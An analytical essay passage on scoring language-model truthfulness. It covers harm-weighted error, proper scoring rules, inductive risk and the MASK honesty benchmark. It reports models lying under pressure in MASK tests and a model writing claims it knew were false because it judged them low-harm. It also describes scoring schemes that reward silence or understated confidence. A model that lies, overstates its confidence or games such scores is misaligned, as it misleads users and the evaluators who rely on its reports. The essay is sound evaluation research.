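Under the first evaluator, the model scores highest by saying nothing, although silence does more than three times as much harm as the warning. Adding a point for a correct claim wouldn't change the model's best choice, because the warning's expected score would be 0.1 - 0.9, or -0.8, still below zero. The warning does less harm than silence whenever the chance of a heart attack is above 1 in 51, or about 2%.

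But in giving the warning, the model would be saying that this is an emergency while believing that it probably isn't, much like the model that answered 3 grams to avoid the larger penalty. A more honest reply is "There is perhaps a one in ten chance that this is a heart attack, so go to hospital now." The evaluator can score the stated probability with a proper rule and the recommendation by its consequences. The threshold loss does this, with a cut-off of 1 in 51 in this case.

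In a test without stated confidence, the evaluator can put a price on abstaining. If an abstention loses A points instead of scoring 0, the confidence threshold for answering falls from L/(1 + L) to

(L - A)/(1 + L).

With an error penalty L of 9, deducting 4 points for an abstention lowers the confidence threshold for answering from 90% to 50%. If a user has already taken six grams of paracetamol and asks about the daily limit, "I don't know" might leave her at home, whereas "I don't know, but call a poison centre now" would probably protect her. Both are abstentions, so a single penalty for all abstentions would be wrong for at least one of them.

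NOHARM provides the best evidence that omissions matter in practice. They made up more than 80% of the severe errors, and nearly all the models had lower recall than precision. Wu and colleagues also calculated the result for a hypothetical system that never recommends anything. It risked severe harm in 37% of the cases, more than any of the 24 real systems. A score that penalized only false claims would still give this system a perfect result, because it would never make one.

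The share of omissions probably overstates the danger. The benchmark expects a complete plan, including counselling and follow-up, and many of the omissions were of these steps. Wu and colleagues note that the strict grading often counted an action as missing when the plan implied it without stating it. A doctor reading the plan might well have done some of these things anyway. This objection applies less to the silent system's result, because its 37% includes only cases where all three physicians thought that omitting a particular action would be severely harmful.

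An evaluator who penalizes omissions must also penalize unnecessary advice, or models could score well by sending everyone to hospital. In NOHARM, needless scans and referrals lower precision, and Doshi's follow-up rates over-reacting to a mild symptom as seriously as playing down one that might need treatment. Both count only harm to the patient who asked. NOHARM had physicians leave out costs to the health system, so the score doesn't include the harm when a needless visit delays someone else's care.

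## The objection that harm is no part of truthfulness

Even if physicians agreed on every harm weight, a critic could still object that harm is not part of truthfulness, so the result should not be called a truthfulness score.

1. If two models' claims stand in the same relation to the truth and to what the models believe, a truthfulness score should rank the models equally.
2. A harm-weighted score can rank such models differently.
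3. Therefore, a harm-weighted score measures something other than truthfulness.

An example supports premise 2. Two models answer the same twenty questions, ten about film dates and ten about drug doses, and believe everything they say. One gets every date wrong and every dose right, and the other does the opposite. Each has made ten true claims and ten false ones. If the scoring deducts 1 point for each false date and 10 for each false dose, the model with the wrong dates loses 10 points and the model with the wrong doses loses 100.

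The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who wants to keep the name "truthfulness" has to reject premise 1. Its weak point is the phrase "the same relation", which is justified only if false claims are interchangeable whenever the model is equally sure of them.

### Six cases

The table compares three simple scores, all counted in points lost. The truthfulness score deducts 1 point for each false claim. The honesty score deducts 1 point for each claim that contradicts what the model believes. The harm-weighted score deducts 10 points for a false claim that could injure someone and 1 point for any other false claim.

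| Case | Truthfulness | Honesty | Harm-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless lie: the model believes *Vertigo* came out in 1958 and says 1956 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dangerous mistake: the model believes the paracetamol limit is 8 grams and says so | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Ten sincere errors about film dates | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Ten sincere errors about doses | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| Protective lie: a violent man asks for his ex-partner's address, and the model knows it but gives a false one | 1 | 1 | 1 |
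| Harmful truth: the model gives him the real address | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The harmless lie scores worse than the dangerous mistake on honesty, better on the harm-weighted score, and the same on truthfulness. Someone who took the harm-weighted score for a measure of honesty would trust the model that lied more than the one that made a mistake. That could be a bad choice even for avoiding injuries, because a model that lies about films may also lie about doses.

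The two replies about the address show that the harm-weighted score doesn't simply measure harm either. Giving the man the real address does the most damage but loses no points, because a harm weight multiplies an error and a true claim contains none. If the false address belonged to a stranger, the evaluator might deduct 10 points for the lie instead of 1, which would widen the gap between the two scores. Harm affects the size of the deduction for a falsehood, but it never makes a falsehood score higher than the truth. An evaluator who wanted the protective lie to score higher would have to reward a false claim, and few people would still call that a truthfulness score.

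### Telling lies from mistakes

The honesty column is the hardest to fill in, because the evaluator has to find out what the model believes, which early benchmarks didn't measure. In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that many people get wrong because of popular misconceptions. One asks what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, and another asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack. TruthfulQA penalizes a false answer equally on both, although only the one about coughing could lead to someone's death. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model can pass by declining to comment.

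The best model at the time gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human. Ren and colleagues recount that larger models tended to do worse because they repeated misconceptions more often. That trend reversed as models grew still larger, and scores now rise with scale.

TruthfulQA can't distinguish a model that believes a misconception from one that repeats it despite believing otherwise, and a model can improve its score just by gaining factual knowledge. Ren and colleagues complain that developers nevertheless treat tests of this kind as tests of honesty. They cite a 2023 document in which Anthropic described its honesty evaluations as checking whether models give accurate and factual information.

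Their own benchmark, MASK, has 1,500 examples, each built around a factual claim such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The researchers give the model a prompt that pressures it to say something false. For instance, the prompt may tell the model certain facts privately and encourage it to give the user a different story, or it may ask the model to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods. In separate conversations, they ask about the same claim neutrally three times. For true-or-false claims, they add two related questions to check that the model's answers are consistent. They skip these steps when the prompt itself supplies the facts. A second language model identifies the value each reply commits to, and a program compares the values.

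The automatic procedure counts a reply as a lie if the statement made under pressure differs from the model's belief, and records an inaccuracy if the belief differs from the truth. It matched Ren and colleagues' hand labels 86.4% of the time on 150 examples. When they removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied in its earlier replies, its answers matched the procedure's results in 83.6% of cases.

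The table gives percentages for four of the models in the 2025 study. "Neither" covers evasive replies, refusals and cases where the model had no consistent belief.

| Model | Honest | Lied | Neither | Accurate beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 44.5 | 33.7 | 78.6 |
| Grok 2 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 22.8 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9 | 13.1 | 73.0 | 23.0 |

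Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (-0.60). Accuracy and honesty therefore seem to be separate properties, as the critic assumes.

The fall in honesty among larger models is less certain than it looks. The main score is 100 minus the percentage of lies, so a model can score well without stating its belief. The very small Llama 3.2 1B gets 86.9 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gets 73.4, even though Claude stated its belief more than three times as often. When they took a position, Llama lied about half the time and Claude lied 36% of the time. Ren and colleagues repeated the analysis without the examples on which a model had no belief. The correlation between model size and honesty weakened, and it disappeared under a stricter test that ran each prompt ten times. The evidence that larger models were no more honest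 is stronger than the evidence that they were less honest.

*Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a blog post previewing a replication, covers seven newer models without naming them. Most fit the old trend or fell below it, but two were much more honest than it predicted and also among the most accurate. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 private examples, the top score is 96.3, Claude Sonnet 4 with extended thinking has 95.3 and DeepSeek R1 has 57.3. Evasive replies and missing beliefs count as not lying in these scores and make up roughly 25% to 35% of each model's total, so a model with a score of 96 may have stated its belief on only about two thirds of the examples.

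### A harmless lie in practice

Anthropic's recent models give a real example of the harmless lie. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of the company's results from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had an honesty rate of 95.4% on MASK. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that this model had a lower rate than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. Mythos 5.1 was more willing to write that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids when an application developer's instructions pushed it to. It identified the claims as false in its written reasoning but went along with them, partly because it judged the reply to be "low-harm".

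The same model's net score on the factual questions of AA-Omniscience was 0.57, slightly lower than its predecessor Mythos 5's, but the difference was within the margin of error. This truthfulness score therefore showed almost no change while the honesty score fell. A harm-weighted score would have given these lies the lowest weight, so a developer who used one to measure honesty could have missed the decline. This supports the critic's conclusion, at least about honesty.

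Some of the statements may not have been lies. Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's belief and that the model intends someone to accept. They wrote the prompts so that a false reply would plausibly mislead someone, but they didn't check the model's intent in each case. A model asked to play a conspiracy theorist may be acting a part rather than trying to deceive.

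MASK also misses the kind of dishonesty in the paracetamol example, where the model was 60% sure and reported 95%. Its statement under pressure and its answer to a neutral question could both be "8 grams", so the benchmark would count it as honest. Anthropic reported this type of error in July 2026, finding a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Opus 5 also made up slightly more facts than the older Opus 4.8, despite being more accurate overall.

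### Construct validity

In psychology, a construct is a property that nobody can measure directly, such as extraversion or mathematical ability, and a test has construct validity if it measures the construct it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies this idea to language model benchmarks and distinguishes several kinds of evidence for construct validity. A test has content validity if its tasks cover all the important aspects of the construct. It has convergent validity if its results agree with those of other tests of the same construct, and discriminant validity if its results don't follow those of tests of other constructs.

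*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats convergent and discriminant validity as the core of the idea, following a 1955 paper by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. The simplest mathematical version is a latent factor model. In its basic form, a model's score on test j is

score on test j = aⱼ × ability + error,

where aⱼ is how strongly the test depends on the hidden ability and the error includes whatever is peculiar to that test. If two tests measure the same ability, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other.

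TruthfulQA has poor discriminant validity as a test of honesty because its scores now rise with model scale, as general knowledge does. MASK does better, since its honesty and accuracy scores moved in opposite directions in the original study.

An evaluator could examine a harm-weighted score in the same way, by testing many models and checking which other measures the score correlates with. If it correlated more closely with medical knowledge or a tendency to decline questions than with unweighted truthfulness, the name "truthfulness" would be misleading. A closer correlation with unweighted truthfulness would be less informative, because two scores that measure different things can still rise and fall together if both depend on general knowledge.

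A defender of harm weights can appeal to content validity. A truthfulness test that covers only film dates and capital cities leaves out most of the claims that people rely on. The evaluator has to decide which claims to include, and that choice has the same effect as weighting them.

### Weights as a choice of questions

Leaving a question out of a test gives it a weight of zero. MASK did this when it removed trivial or obvious lies and avoided examples without consequences, such as a request to say that the moon is made of cheese. The aim was realistic deception, and the remaining examples still measure honesty.

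The same reasoning extends to larger weights. In the example with twenty questions, the evaluator could replace the ten dose questions, each with a weight of 10, with a hundred dose questions of similar difficulty, each with a weight of 1. The model that was wrong about films would then make 10 errors in 110 questions, and the model that was wrong about doses would make 100. These totals match the weighted ones, but the scoring uses no harm weights. If the longer test measures truthfulness about films and drugs, it is hard to deny that the weighted one does too. Premise 1 is therefore too strong, because two models can make the same number of errors on one test and different numbers on another even when both tests measure truthfulness.

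The critic can answer that some mixtures of questions are better than others. If one in a hundred of a model's claims in ordinary use concerns drug doses, a test with the same proportion estimates how often the model's claims are true, which a test made up mostly of dose questions doesn't do. This is a fair point, but it limits what an evaluator may conclude from the weighted score without showing that the score is unrelated to truthfulness.

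The comparison with a longer test works only for question weights. No mixture of questions reproduces an outcome weight, because the evaluator would have to add copies of a question only when the model got it wrong. Outcome weights and answer weights can also reward a model for misstating its beliefs, so the critic is right that such scores don't measure honesty.

Weights that depend on the listener are also vulnerable to this objection. Suppose a developer puts two copies of the same model into a quiz app and a pharmacy app, and both give the same wrong dose limit with the same confidence. If the penalty is 1 in the quiz app and 10 in the pharmacy app, the copies get different scores although their claims and beliefs are identical. The critic doesn't have to assume that all falsehoods are interchangeable here, because both copies state the same falsehood. The score may be a good guide to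 where the model is safe to use, but the difference between the copies' scores can't reflect a difference in truthfulness.

### Significant truths

An evaluation can weight errors unequally for reasons other than ethics. Imagine two history textbooks with ten false sentences each. One gives the wrong birth years for ten minor officials, and the other gets the order of events leading to the First World War wrong. Most readers would call the second book less accurate without considering whether its errors could hurt anyone.

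In *The Advancement of Science* (1993), the philosopher Philip Kitcher argues that scientists aim at significant truths, not at truths as such, because trivial truths are easy to collect. Someone could fill a library with accurate measurements of the objects on a desk without advancing any science. If some truths matter more than others even to a person who only wants to understand the world, giving those truths more weight in a truthfulness score would not be an ethical judgment.

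Counting every false claim equally also requires the evaluator to choose what counts as one claim. "The limit is 8 grams, for adults of any age" could be one false claim or two, depending on how the evaluator divides it. Weighting by significance at least makes the choice explicit.

This reply refutes the assumption that all falsehoods are interchangeable, but it doesn't justify weighting them by harm. A wrong mass for the electron would undermine much of physics, yet a chatbot that stated it would be unlikely to injure anyone. A chatbot that gave the wrong daily limit for one drug could kill a patient, though the rest of pharmacology would be unaffected. A physicist weighting by significance might give the electron error 10 and the drug error 1, while a physician weighting by harm would do the opposite. Someone who wants to weight drug doses heavily still has to explain why injury is the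 right measure of importance.

Kitcher's later work makes the separation less tidy. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), he argues that significance depends on people's interests, including practical ones, and that there is no clean division between questions worth asking for their own sake and questions worth asking because the answers are useful. If he is right, a practical concern such as avoiding injuries may already be part of what makes a truth significant. But then the defender can no longer promise a weighting free of such concerns, which was the attraction of appealing to significance. (Whether any score can avoid judgments about costs is a separate question.)

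### Negligent falsehoods

Evans and colleagues reply differently in *Truthful AI*. They propose that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known this. They present the standard as a generalisation of lying that is easier to assess, because evaluators don't need to know what the system believed. A model that sincerely gives 8 grams as the paracetamol limit isn't lying, but it would violate the standard if it could have checked the figure.

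The definition doesn't mention harm, but harm can enter through the word "unacceptably". A 5% chance of error may be acceptable for a film's release date and unacceptable for a drug dose. The American judge Learned Hand suggested a similar test for negligence in 1947, under which a person is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of an injury multiplied by its severity.

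In the case of the invented answers, suppose that the effort of looking up a fact is equivalent to 0.1 units of harm, a wrong film date does 1 unit of harm and a wrong dose does 10. Both answers were false, but the model was negligent only in failing to check the dose. It was 95% sure of the date, so the expected harm was 0.05, which didn't justify the effort of checking. It was 60% sure of the dose, so the expected harm was 4, far more than the effort of checking.

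On this view, harm belongs in a standard for truthful behaviour because a careful speaker checks more when a mistake could injure someone. (Philosophers disagree about whether higher stakes also raise the evidence a speaker needs before asserting something.) The critic can accept that harm belongs in the standard and still deny that it belongs in the measurement. An evaluator could require a lower error rate for drug doses than for film release dates while counting errors the same way for both, just as a town can lower the speed limit outside a school without adjusting the speedometers of passing cars.

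The reply works better against someone who uses "truthful" to describe a speaker's character. People who call a witness truthful often mean that she takes care to get things right, as well as that her statements are true. In that sense, carelessness about a dose counts against her more than carelessness about a film. But *Truthful AI* treats truthfulness as a matter of what a system says rather than its motives, which is closer to the critic's usage.

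### Renaming the score

The simplest response is to call the score "harm-weighted error" instead of "truthfulness". The evaluator can then accept the critic's conclusion without losing anything, because a score doesn't need to measure truthfulness to be useful. This fully answers the objection to question weights, since the new name describes the calculation and readers can see that the score doesn't show how often the model was wrong.

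"Safety score" would be a worse name, because the model that gave a violent man his ex-partner's address lost no points, and a model that never answers would lose none either. "Honesty score" would also be wrong, since a model loses fewer points for a harmless lie than for a sincere mistake about a dose.

If a score uses an outcome weight, calling it "harm-weighted error" doesn't stop it from rewarding the model for understating its confidence, and a developer who trains on the score will reinforce that habit. The evaluator has to change the formula, for example by weighting the cut-offs at which users act.

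## Whether a score for probabilities can be free of value judgments

An evaluator who renames a harm-weighted score concedes that ordinary scores measure truthfulness without any judgment about how bad different errors are. A defender of harm weights may reject this, arguing that every score already contains a judgment about which errors matter most. If so, an evaluator who adds harm weights is only making explicit a judgment that other evaluators make without noticing. Philosophers of science had a similar argument in the 1950s about whether scientists can do their work without deciding how bad different mistakes would be.

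### Accepting a claim or reporting its probability

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Richard Rudner (1953) argued that scientists can't avoid making value judgments in their work. Part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so accepting one means deciding that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be ethically. People want much more evidence before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had been that the first atomic bomb wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that was sure enough.

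Statistical tests make the decision about how much risk of error to accept explicit. A researcher who tests at the 5% level accepts a one in twenty chance of finding an effect when there is none, and no data can show that this is the right level.

Rudner gave little weight to the familiar argument that values influence which problems scientists study, because an opponent can reply that choosing a problem comes before the science itself. That reply doesn't work for accepting a hypothesis. It also fails for a test in which a language model must either answer or abstain, since the facts about paracetamol don't determine how many points the evaluator should deduct for a wrong dose.

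Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. Suppose, with invented numbers, that tests make it 98% probable that the batch is safe, and that a vet inoculating pet monkeys needs 95% while a doctor inoculating children needs 99.99%. The scientist would mislead the doctor by accepting the hypothesis and the vet by rejecting it. Always applying the strictest standard would be wrong for everyone with less at stake. The scientist should report the 98% probability to both and let them decide.

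Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that to determine that the probability is 98% is to accept the hypothesis that it is 98%, which again requires deciding that the evidence is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses, but he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that his view doesn't much resemble science as people know it. Physics textbooks, for example, state Maxwell's equations as laws without giving them a probability.

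Proper scores provide a firmer answer to Rudner than Jeffrey gave. A model that is 60% sure of a claim does best by reporting 60% under the Brier score, under the 6c score (the proper score that gives more weight to high cut-offs), and under either score multiplied by ten. Reporting a probability is still a decision, as Rudner says, but the best report doesn't depend on how bad an error would be. Accepting a claim, by contrast, requires more confidence when being wrong would do more harm.

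This answer takes the model's belief as given, so it doesn't cover how much checking the model should do first. It also assumes that the model can report any probability. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), defends Rudner's conclusion partly by generalizing his assumption about the form in which scientists must report their results. The form can matter a good deal, for example when a model is 30% sure of a claim but the evaluator lets it answer only 0%, 50% or 100%.

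| Report | Expected Brier loss | Expected 6c loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.325 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 1.40 |

The model's best report is 50% under the Brier score and 0% under the 6c score, so the weighting of errors affects what it should report. A finer scale reduces this effect. If the model can report any whole percentage, its best reports under any two strictly proper scores differ by at most one percentage point.

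Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, gives a version of Jeffrey's reply that fits scientists who can't always state exact probabilities. The value-free ideal is that moral and political values shouldn't help to justify scientific findings. Betz argues that scientists can meet this ideal by making their uncertainty explicit and wording their findings carefully, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does. In the panel's reports, *likely* means a probability of at least 66%. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* objects that the panel still has to "translate" its claims. The three-point scale shows one way a translation can depend on how harmful different errors would be, though it is also a reason to ask models for percentages instead of phrases.

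### Judgments made before anyone computes a score

Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), thinks Jeffrey looked for values too late. The term "inductive risk" comes from Carl Hempel, who used it for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. When such an error could injure people, the risk includes harm. Douglas argues that scientists take these risks well before they accept or reject a hypothesis, when they choose a method, label their data and interpret the results. People who later use the findings can't allow for these judgments if they don't know about them.

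Her main example is a study of dioxin that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. They gave female rats different doses for two years and looked for liver tumours. Other pathologists examined the same slides in 1980 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours. The 1990 review was done at the paper industry's request by seven pathologists, who settled their disagreements by majority vote. Calling every borderline growth harmless could leave the public exposed to a dangerous chemical, while calling them all cancerous could impose needless costs on industry. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would normally make either habit less harmful, because the habit would affect the results for treated and untreated rats alike. In this study the doses couldn't be fully hidden, because other liver damage showed which rats had received the higher ones.

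Value judgments can also enter through the labels evaluators give to claims. Using any proper score assumes that someone has correctly labeled each claim true or false, but "a healthy adult can safely take 4 grams a day" is true for most adults and doubtful for a very light one. Suppose evaluators would rather be too strict about doses and label a quarter of the true claims false. A model that is 80% sure of a claim should then expect the label "true" with a probability of 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.6. Its best report under any strictly proper score is 60%, because the score is calculated from the label. An outcome weight of about 2.7 on false claims would produce the same understatement, although the score here is unweighted.

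Jeffrey's reply keeps the report free of value judgments only if the labels don't already reflect someone's caution. Evaluators can reduce this problem by marking doubtful claims and scoring them separately, which is similar to what Betz recommends for findings.

### Costs inside the formula

An evaluator who wants a single total has to choose a formula, even with a fine scale and perfect labels. Jeffrey raised a similar problem in a footnote. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had developed a family of formulas for calculating how probable the evidence makes a hypothesis, and had described the choice between them as a practical decision. Jeffrey suspected that Rudner's difficulty might arise again in making that choice.

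Choosing between proper scores looks like choosing whose losses matter. In Schervish's representation, every proper score adds up the losses of people who act at different cut-offs, with some weight on each cut-off. Reid and Williamson note that two scores with the same weights are the same score. The Brier score weights all cut-offs equally, while the logarithmic score puts most of its weight near 0 and 1. The economist Reinhard Selten saw the choice as a value judgment. In a passage that Dimitriadis and colleagues quote, he wrote that the logarithmic score implies the judgment "that small differences between small probabilities should be taken very seriously", and called that judgment unacceptable.

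The choice of score can decide which of two forecasters ranks higher. Suppose forecaster A gives a true claim a probability of 1.0 but overrates a false claim at 0.78. Forecaster B gives the false claim 0 but underrates the true one at 0.2.

| Score | A's total loss | B's total loss | Lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.608 | 0.640 | A |
| 6c | 0.949 | 0.896 | B |

Splitting the totals by cut-off shows where the disagreement comes from. A user of A's forecasts whose cut-off c is below 0.78 acts on the false claim and loses c. A user of B's forecasts whose cut-off is above 0.2 fails to act on the true claim and loses 1 - c. The last two columns give each forecaster's advantage after weighting.

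| Cut-off | Loss with A | Loss with B | Advantage, Brier | Advantage, 6c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | c | 0 | B by 0.040 | B by 0.016 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | c | 1 - c | A by 0.180 | A by 0.162 |
| 0.5 to 0.78 | c | 1 - c | B by 0.157 | B by 0.323 |
| Above 0.78 | 0 | 1 - c | A by 0.048 | A by 0.124 |
| All | | | A by 0.032 | B by 0.053 |

Both scores give the same answer about whether A or B is better for each user, but they weight users differently. The 6c score reverses the overall result mainly because it doubles B's advantage for users with cut-offs between 0.5 and 0.78. The most cautious users, with cut-offs above 0.78, are better off with A, so the 6c score isn't simply the score for cautious people.

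If there is a fact about which forecaster is more accurate, at least one of these scores ranks them incorrectly. Defenders of harm weights conclude that there is no such fact until someone specifies which errors are worse.

### Accuracy for its own sake

Some philosophers think that reflection on accuracy alone can settle how to measure it. According to accuracy-first epistemology, closeness to the truth is the only thing that makes one set of beliefs better than another, as beliefs. In 1998 James Joyce used this idea to argue that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. Someone who is 60% sure that it will rain and also 60% sure that it won't has a total Brier loss of 0.16 + 0.36, or 0.52, whether or not it rains. Being 50% sure of each would give a loss of 0.50 either way. The incoherent beliefs are therefore less accurate in every possible case, and showing this doesn't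 require considering their practical consequences.

An argument like this needs a suitable measure of accuracy. Joyce held that the requirements on such a measure rest on purely epistemic grounds and don't depend on anyone's preferences, a position that *Epistemic Decision Theory’s Reckoning* calls "epistemic puritanism". In 2009 he started from weaker requirements, which include that moving beliefs closer to the truth must lower the loss and that no rival set of beliefs may beat a coherent one in every possible case. Strict propriety follows from these requirements, but many scores satisfy them, including the Brier score and the 6c score, so they aren't enough to choose between A and B.

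Stronger requirements can rule out every score except the Brier score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes two derivations of this result from 2010, one by Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew and one by Marcello D'Agostino and Corrado Sinigaglia. Pettigrew derived it differently in his 2016 book *Accuracy and the Laws of Credence*, which treats inaccuracy as distance from the beliefs of someone who knows everything and requires that distance to be the same in both directions.

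Selten had given axioms for the quadratic score, the general form of the Brier score, in 1998. He required that:

- renumbering the possible outcomes leaves the score unchanged;
- adding an outcome with zero probability leaves it unchanged;
- honest reporting is the only best strategy;
- when two forecasts disagree and one of them states the true probabilities, the other's expected extra loss is the same whichever of the two is right.

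Only the quadratic score, up to its scale and a constant, satisfies all four axioms. The last, which Selten calls neutrality, is the one that excludes the 6c and logarithmic scores. The table gives the expected extra loss when one forecast is 0.1 and the other is 0.5.

| Score | Truth 0.1, report 0.5 | Truth 0.5, report 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Logarithmic | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 6c | 0.18 | 0.11 |

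A critic can reasonably ask why a person who cares only about truth has to accept a neutral score, which counts an error of 40 points the same in either direction. Neutrality seems natural if error is like distance, which is the same both ways. But William James pointed out that believing truths and avoiding errors are separate aims, and that people may care about them in different proportions. Someone who minds believing falsehoods more than missing truths could prefer the 6c score without having any injury in mind.

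James's point makes the Brier score harder to derive from the idea of accuracy alone, but it also shows that unequal weights needn't be ethical. Hempel's account of inductive risk allows for weights based on values that nobody's safety depends on. As Douglas explains, Hempel thought that when accepting a hypothesis doesn't lead to any particular action, scientists should judge the possible errors by the aims of science, such as a reliable and extensive body of knowledge.

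### The pragmatist reading

Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, doubts that the idea of accuracy alone can justify even propriety. The simplest measure of inaccuracy is the distance between a stated confidence and the truth, so 60% confidence in a true claim is off by 0.4. This measure isn't proper because it rewards exaggeration, giving the same incentives as adding the stated confidence for right answers and subtracting it for wrong ones.

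Levinstein gives the example of drawing a ball at random from an urn that holds one red, one green and one blue ball. Suppose we measure error by adding up the absolute differences between each probability and the truth, which is 1 for the colour drawn and 0 for the others. Whichever ball is drawn, a person who gives each colour a probability of one third has an error of 4/3, while a person who gives each colour zero has an error of only 1. It is absurd for the second person to score better, but the measure does reward beliefs for being closer to the truth, so an accuracy-first philosopher needs some further reason to reject it.

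Levinstein's reason comes from practical decisions. Suppose Alice is deciding whether to take an umbrella. She loses 2 units if she carries it on a dry day, and on a wet day she loses 3 more units if she leaves it at home than if she takes it. She should take it if her confidence in rain is above a cut-off of 2/(2 + 3), or 40%. Usually she forms a belief about the weather before she knows which decisions will depend on it. She can then weight each possible cut-off by the probability that she will face it times the stakes, which are the sum of the two possible losses, and this gives a proper score.

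On this view, the right score depends on the decisions a person expects to make with the probabilities. The Brier score suits someone who expects to face decision thresholds anywhere between 0 and 1, with equal stakes at each. Levinstein wants a score that puts a lot of weight near zero for the chance that his house will burn down, because the difference between 1% and 0.01% affects how much he would pay for insurance. But the difference between one in a million and one in ten million wouldn't change anything he does, so the logarithmic score doesn't quite suit him either.

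The choice of score also affects which evidence is worth having. Levinstein illustrates this with a baseball game, and the same numbers apply to a developer choosing between two fact-checking tools for claims that a model is 50% sure of. One tool moves every claim to either 25% or 75%. The other moves a fifth of the claims to 0% or 100% and leaves the rest at 50%. The expected Brier loss is 0.1875 with the first tool and 0.2 with the second, while the expected logarithmic losses are about 0.56 and 0.55. The developer should therefore buy the first tool if using the Brier score and the second if using the logarithmic score.

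Levinstein's reading answers an objection to harm weights and also supports using them, because the stakes differ between claims as well as between cut-offs. People are far more likely to act on a forecast of rain than on a claim about whether the number of grains of sand in the Sahara is odd, so he lets the forecast count for more in a person's total score. By the same reasoning, a claim about a drug dose should count for more than one about a film's date. The ratio of the harms from the two possible errors determines which cut-off matters, and their sum gives the stakes, which act as a weight on the question. If acting on a false claim about a dose does 9 units of harm and ignoring a true one does 1, the cut-off is 0.9 and the stakes are 10. If each error about a film's date does half a unit of harm, the cut-off is 0.5 and the stakes are 1.

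This makes accuracy depend on the believer's circumstances, which many people will find odd. If Alice moves to a desert, where she hardly ever needs an umbrella, her beliefs about rain get a different score even though neither the beliefs nor the weather has changed. Levinstein allows that the purely epistemic approach may still succeed.

### What the equivalence proves

Schervish's result shows that a Brier loss equals a sum of practical losses with equal weights, but not that this sum is what the Brier score means. An evaluator can choose the score because it satisfies Selten's axioms, without any view about practical losses. Similarly, the average of a list of marks is the number with the smallest total squared distance from them, but a teacher can average marks without thinking about squared distances or judging that one error of four points is as bad as sixteen errors of one point.

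The evaluator's intent matters less once somebody acts on the ranking. If a hospital picks forecaster A because of its lower Brier loss, a nurse with a cut-off of 0.7 acts on the false claim and loses 0.7. With B she would have ignored both claims and lost 0.3. The hospital has therefore favoured some users over others. This makes the equivalence a good reason to check a score's weights before using the score to choose a model, though it remains a poor argument about what accuracy is.

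Proper scores agree in some cases. Every strictly proper score gives its lowest loss to a forecaster who assigns probability 1 to every truth and 0 to every falsehood. Proper scores can also agree about imperfect forecasters. In the solar-flare comparison by Dimitriadis and colleagues, the forecast from the US weather agency NOAA did better than the Korean one at every cut-off, so every proper score ranks it higher. One can therefore call the NOAA forecast more accurate without judging how harmful each kind of error is.

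The weights can change which of two forecasters ranks higher only when each does better at some cut-offs, as A and B do. Proper scores all rank a perfect forecaster first, but they can disagree in these cases, and no language model is perfect. The best two models on ConfidenceBench had almost identical Brier losses, so a different proper score could easily reverse their order.

### What remains when models report probabilities

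Jeffrey wanted scientists to assign probabilities to hypotheses instead of accepting or rejecting them, and a model that states its confidence as a percentage can do this. Even if every score contains a judgment about how bad different errors are, the model's best report under a strictly proper score is its own probability, whatever that judgment is.

An evaluator can partly follow Jeffrey by publishing a graph of the average loss at each cut-off instead of one total. Users can then look up the loss at their own cut-off on this graph, which Dimitriadis and colleagues call a Murphy curve. But a leaderboard needs a single number, so the evaluator has to weight the cut-offs. Equal weights are one choice among many, even if Selten's axioms provide a good reason for choosing them.

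Defenders of harm weights are therefore right that a total can't be neutral between all users, but this supports harm weights less than it seems to. Two people who disagree about how many days of nausea are as bad as one death can still accept the same Brier total, because computing it doesn't require answering that question, but they can't both accept a total that depends on the answer. The unweighted score already involved a choice, but harm weights add a moral disagreement to it. Rudner's advice for science was to be precise about which value judgments people are making, and an evaluator can follow it by publishing the harm weights along with the unweighted result.

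The argument that every score already includes a judgment about how bad different errors are does not support outcome weights. It relies on Schervish's representation, which covers only proper scores, and an outcome weight makes a score improper.

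## Whether higher stakes raise the evidence an assertion needs
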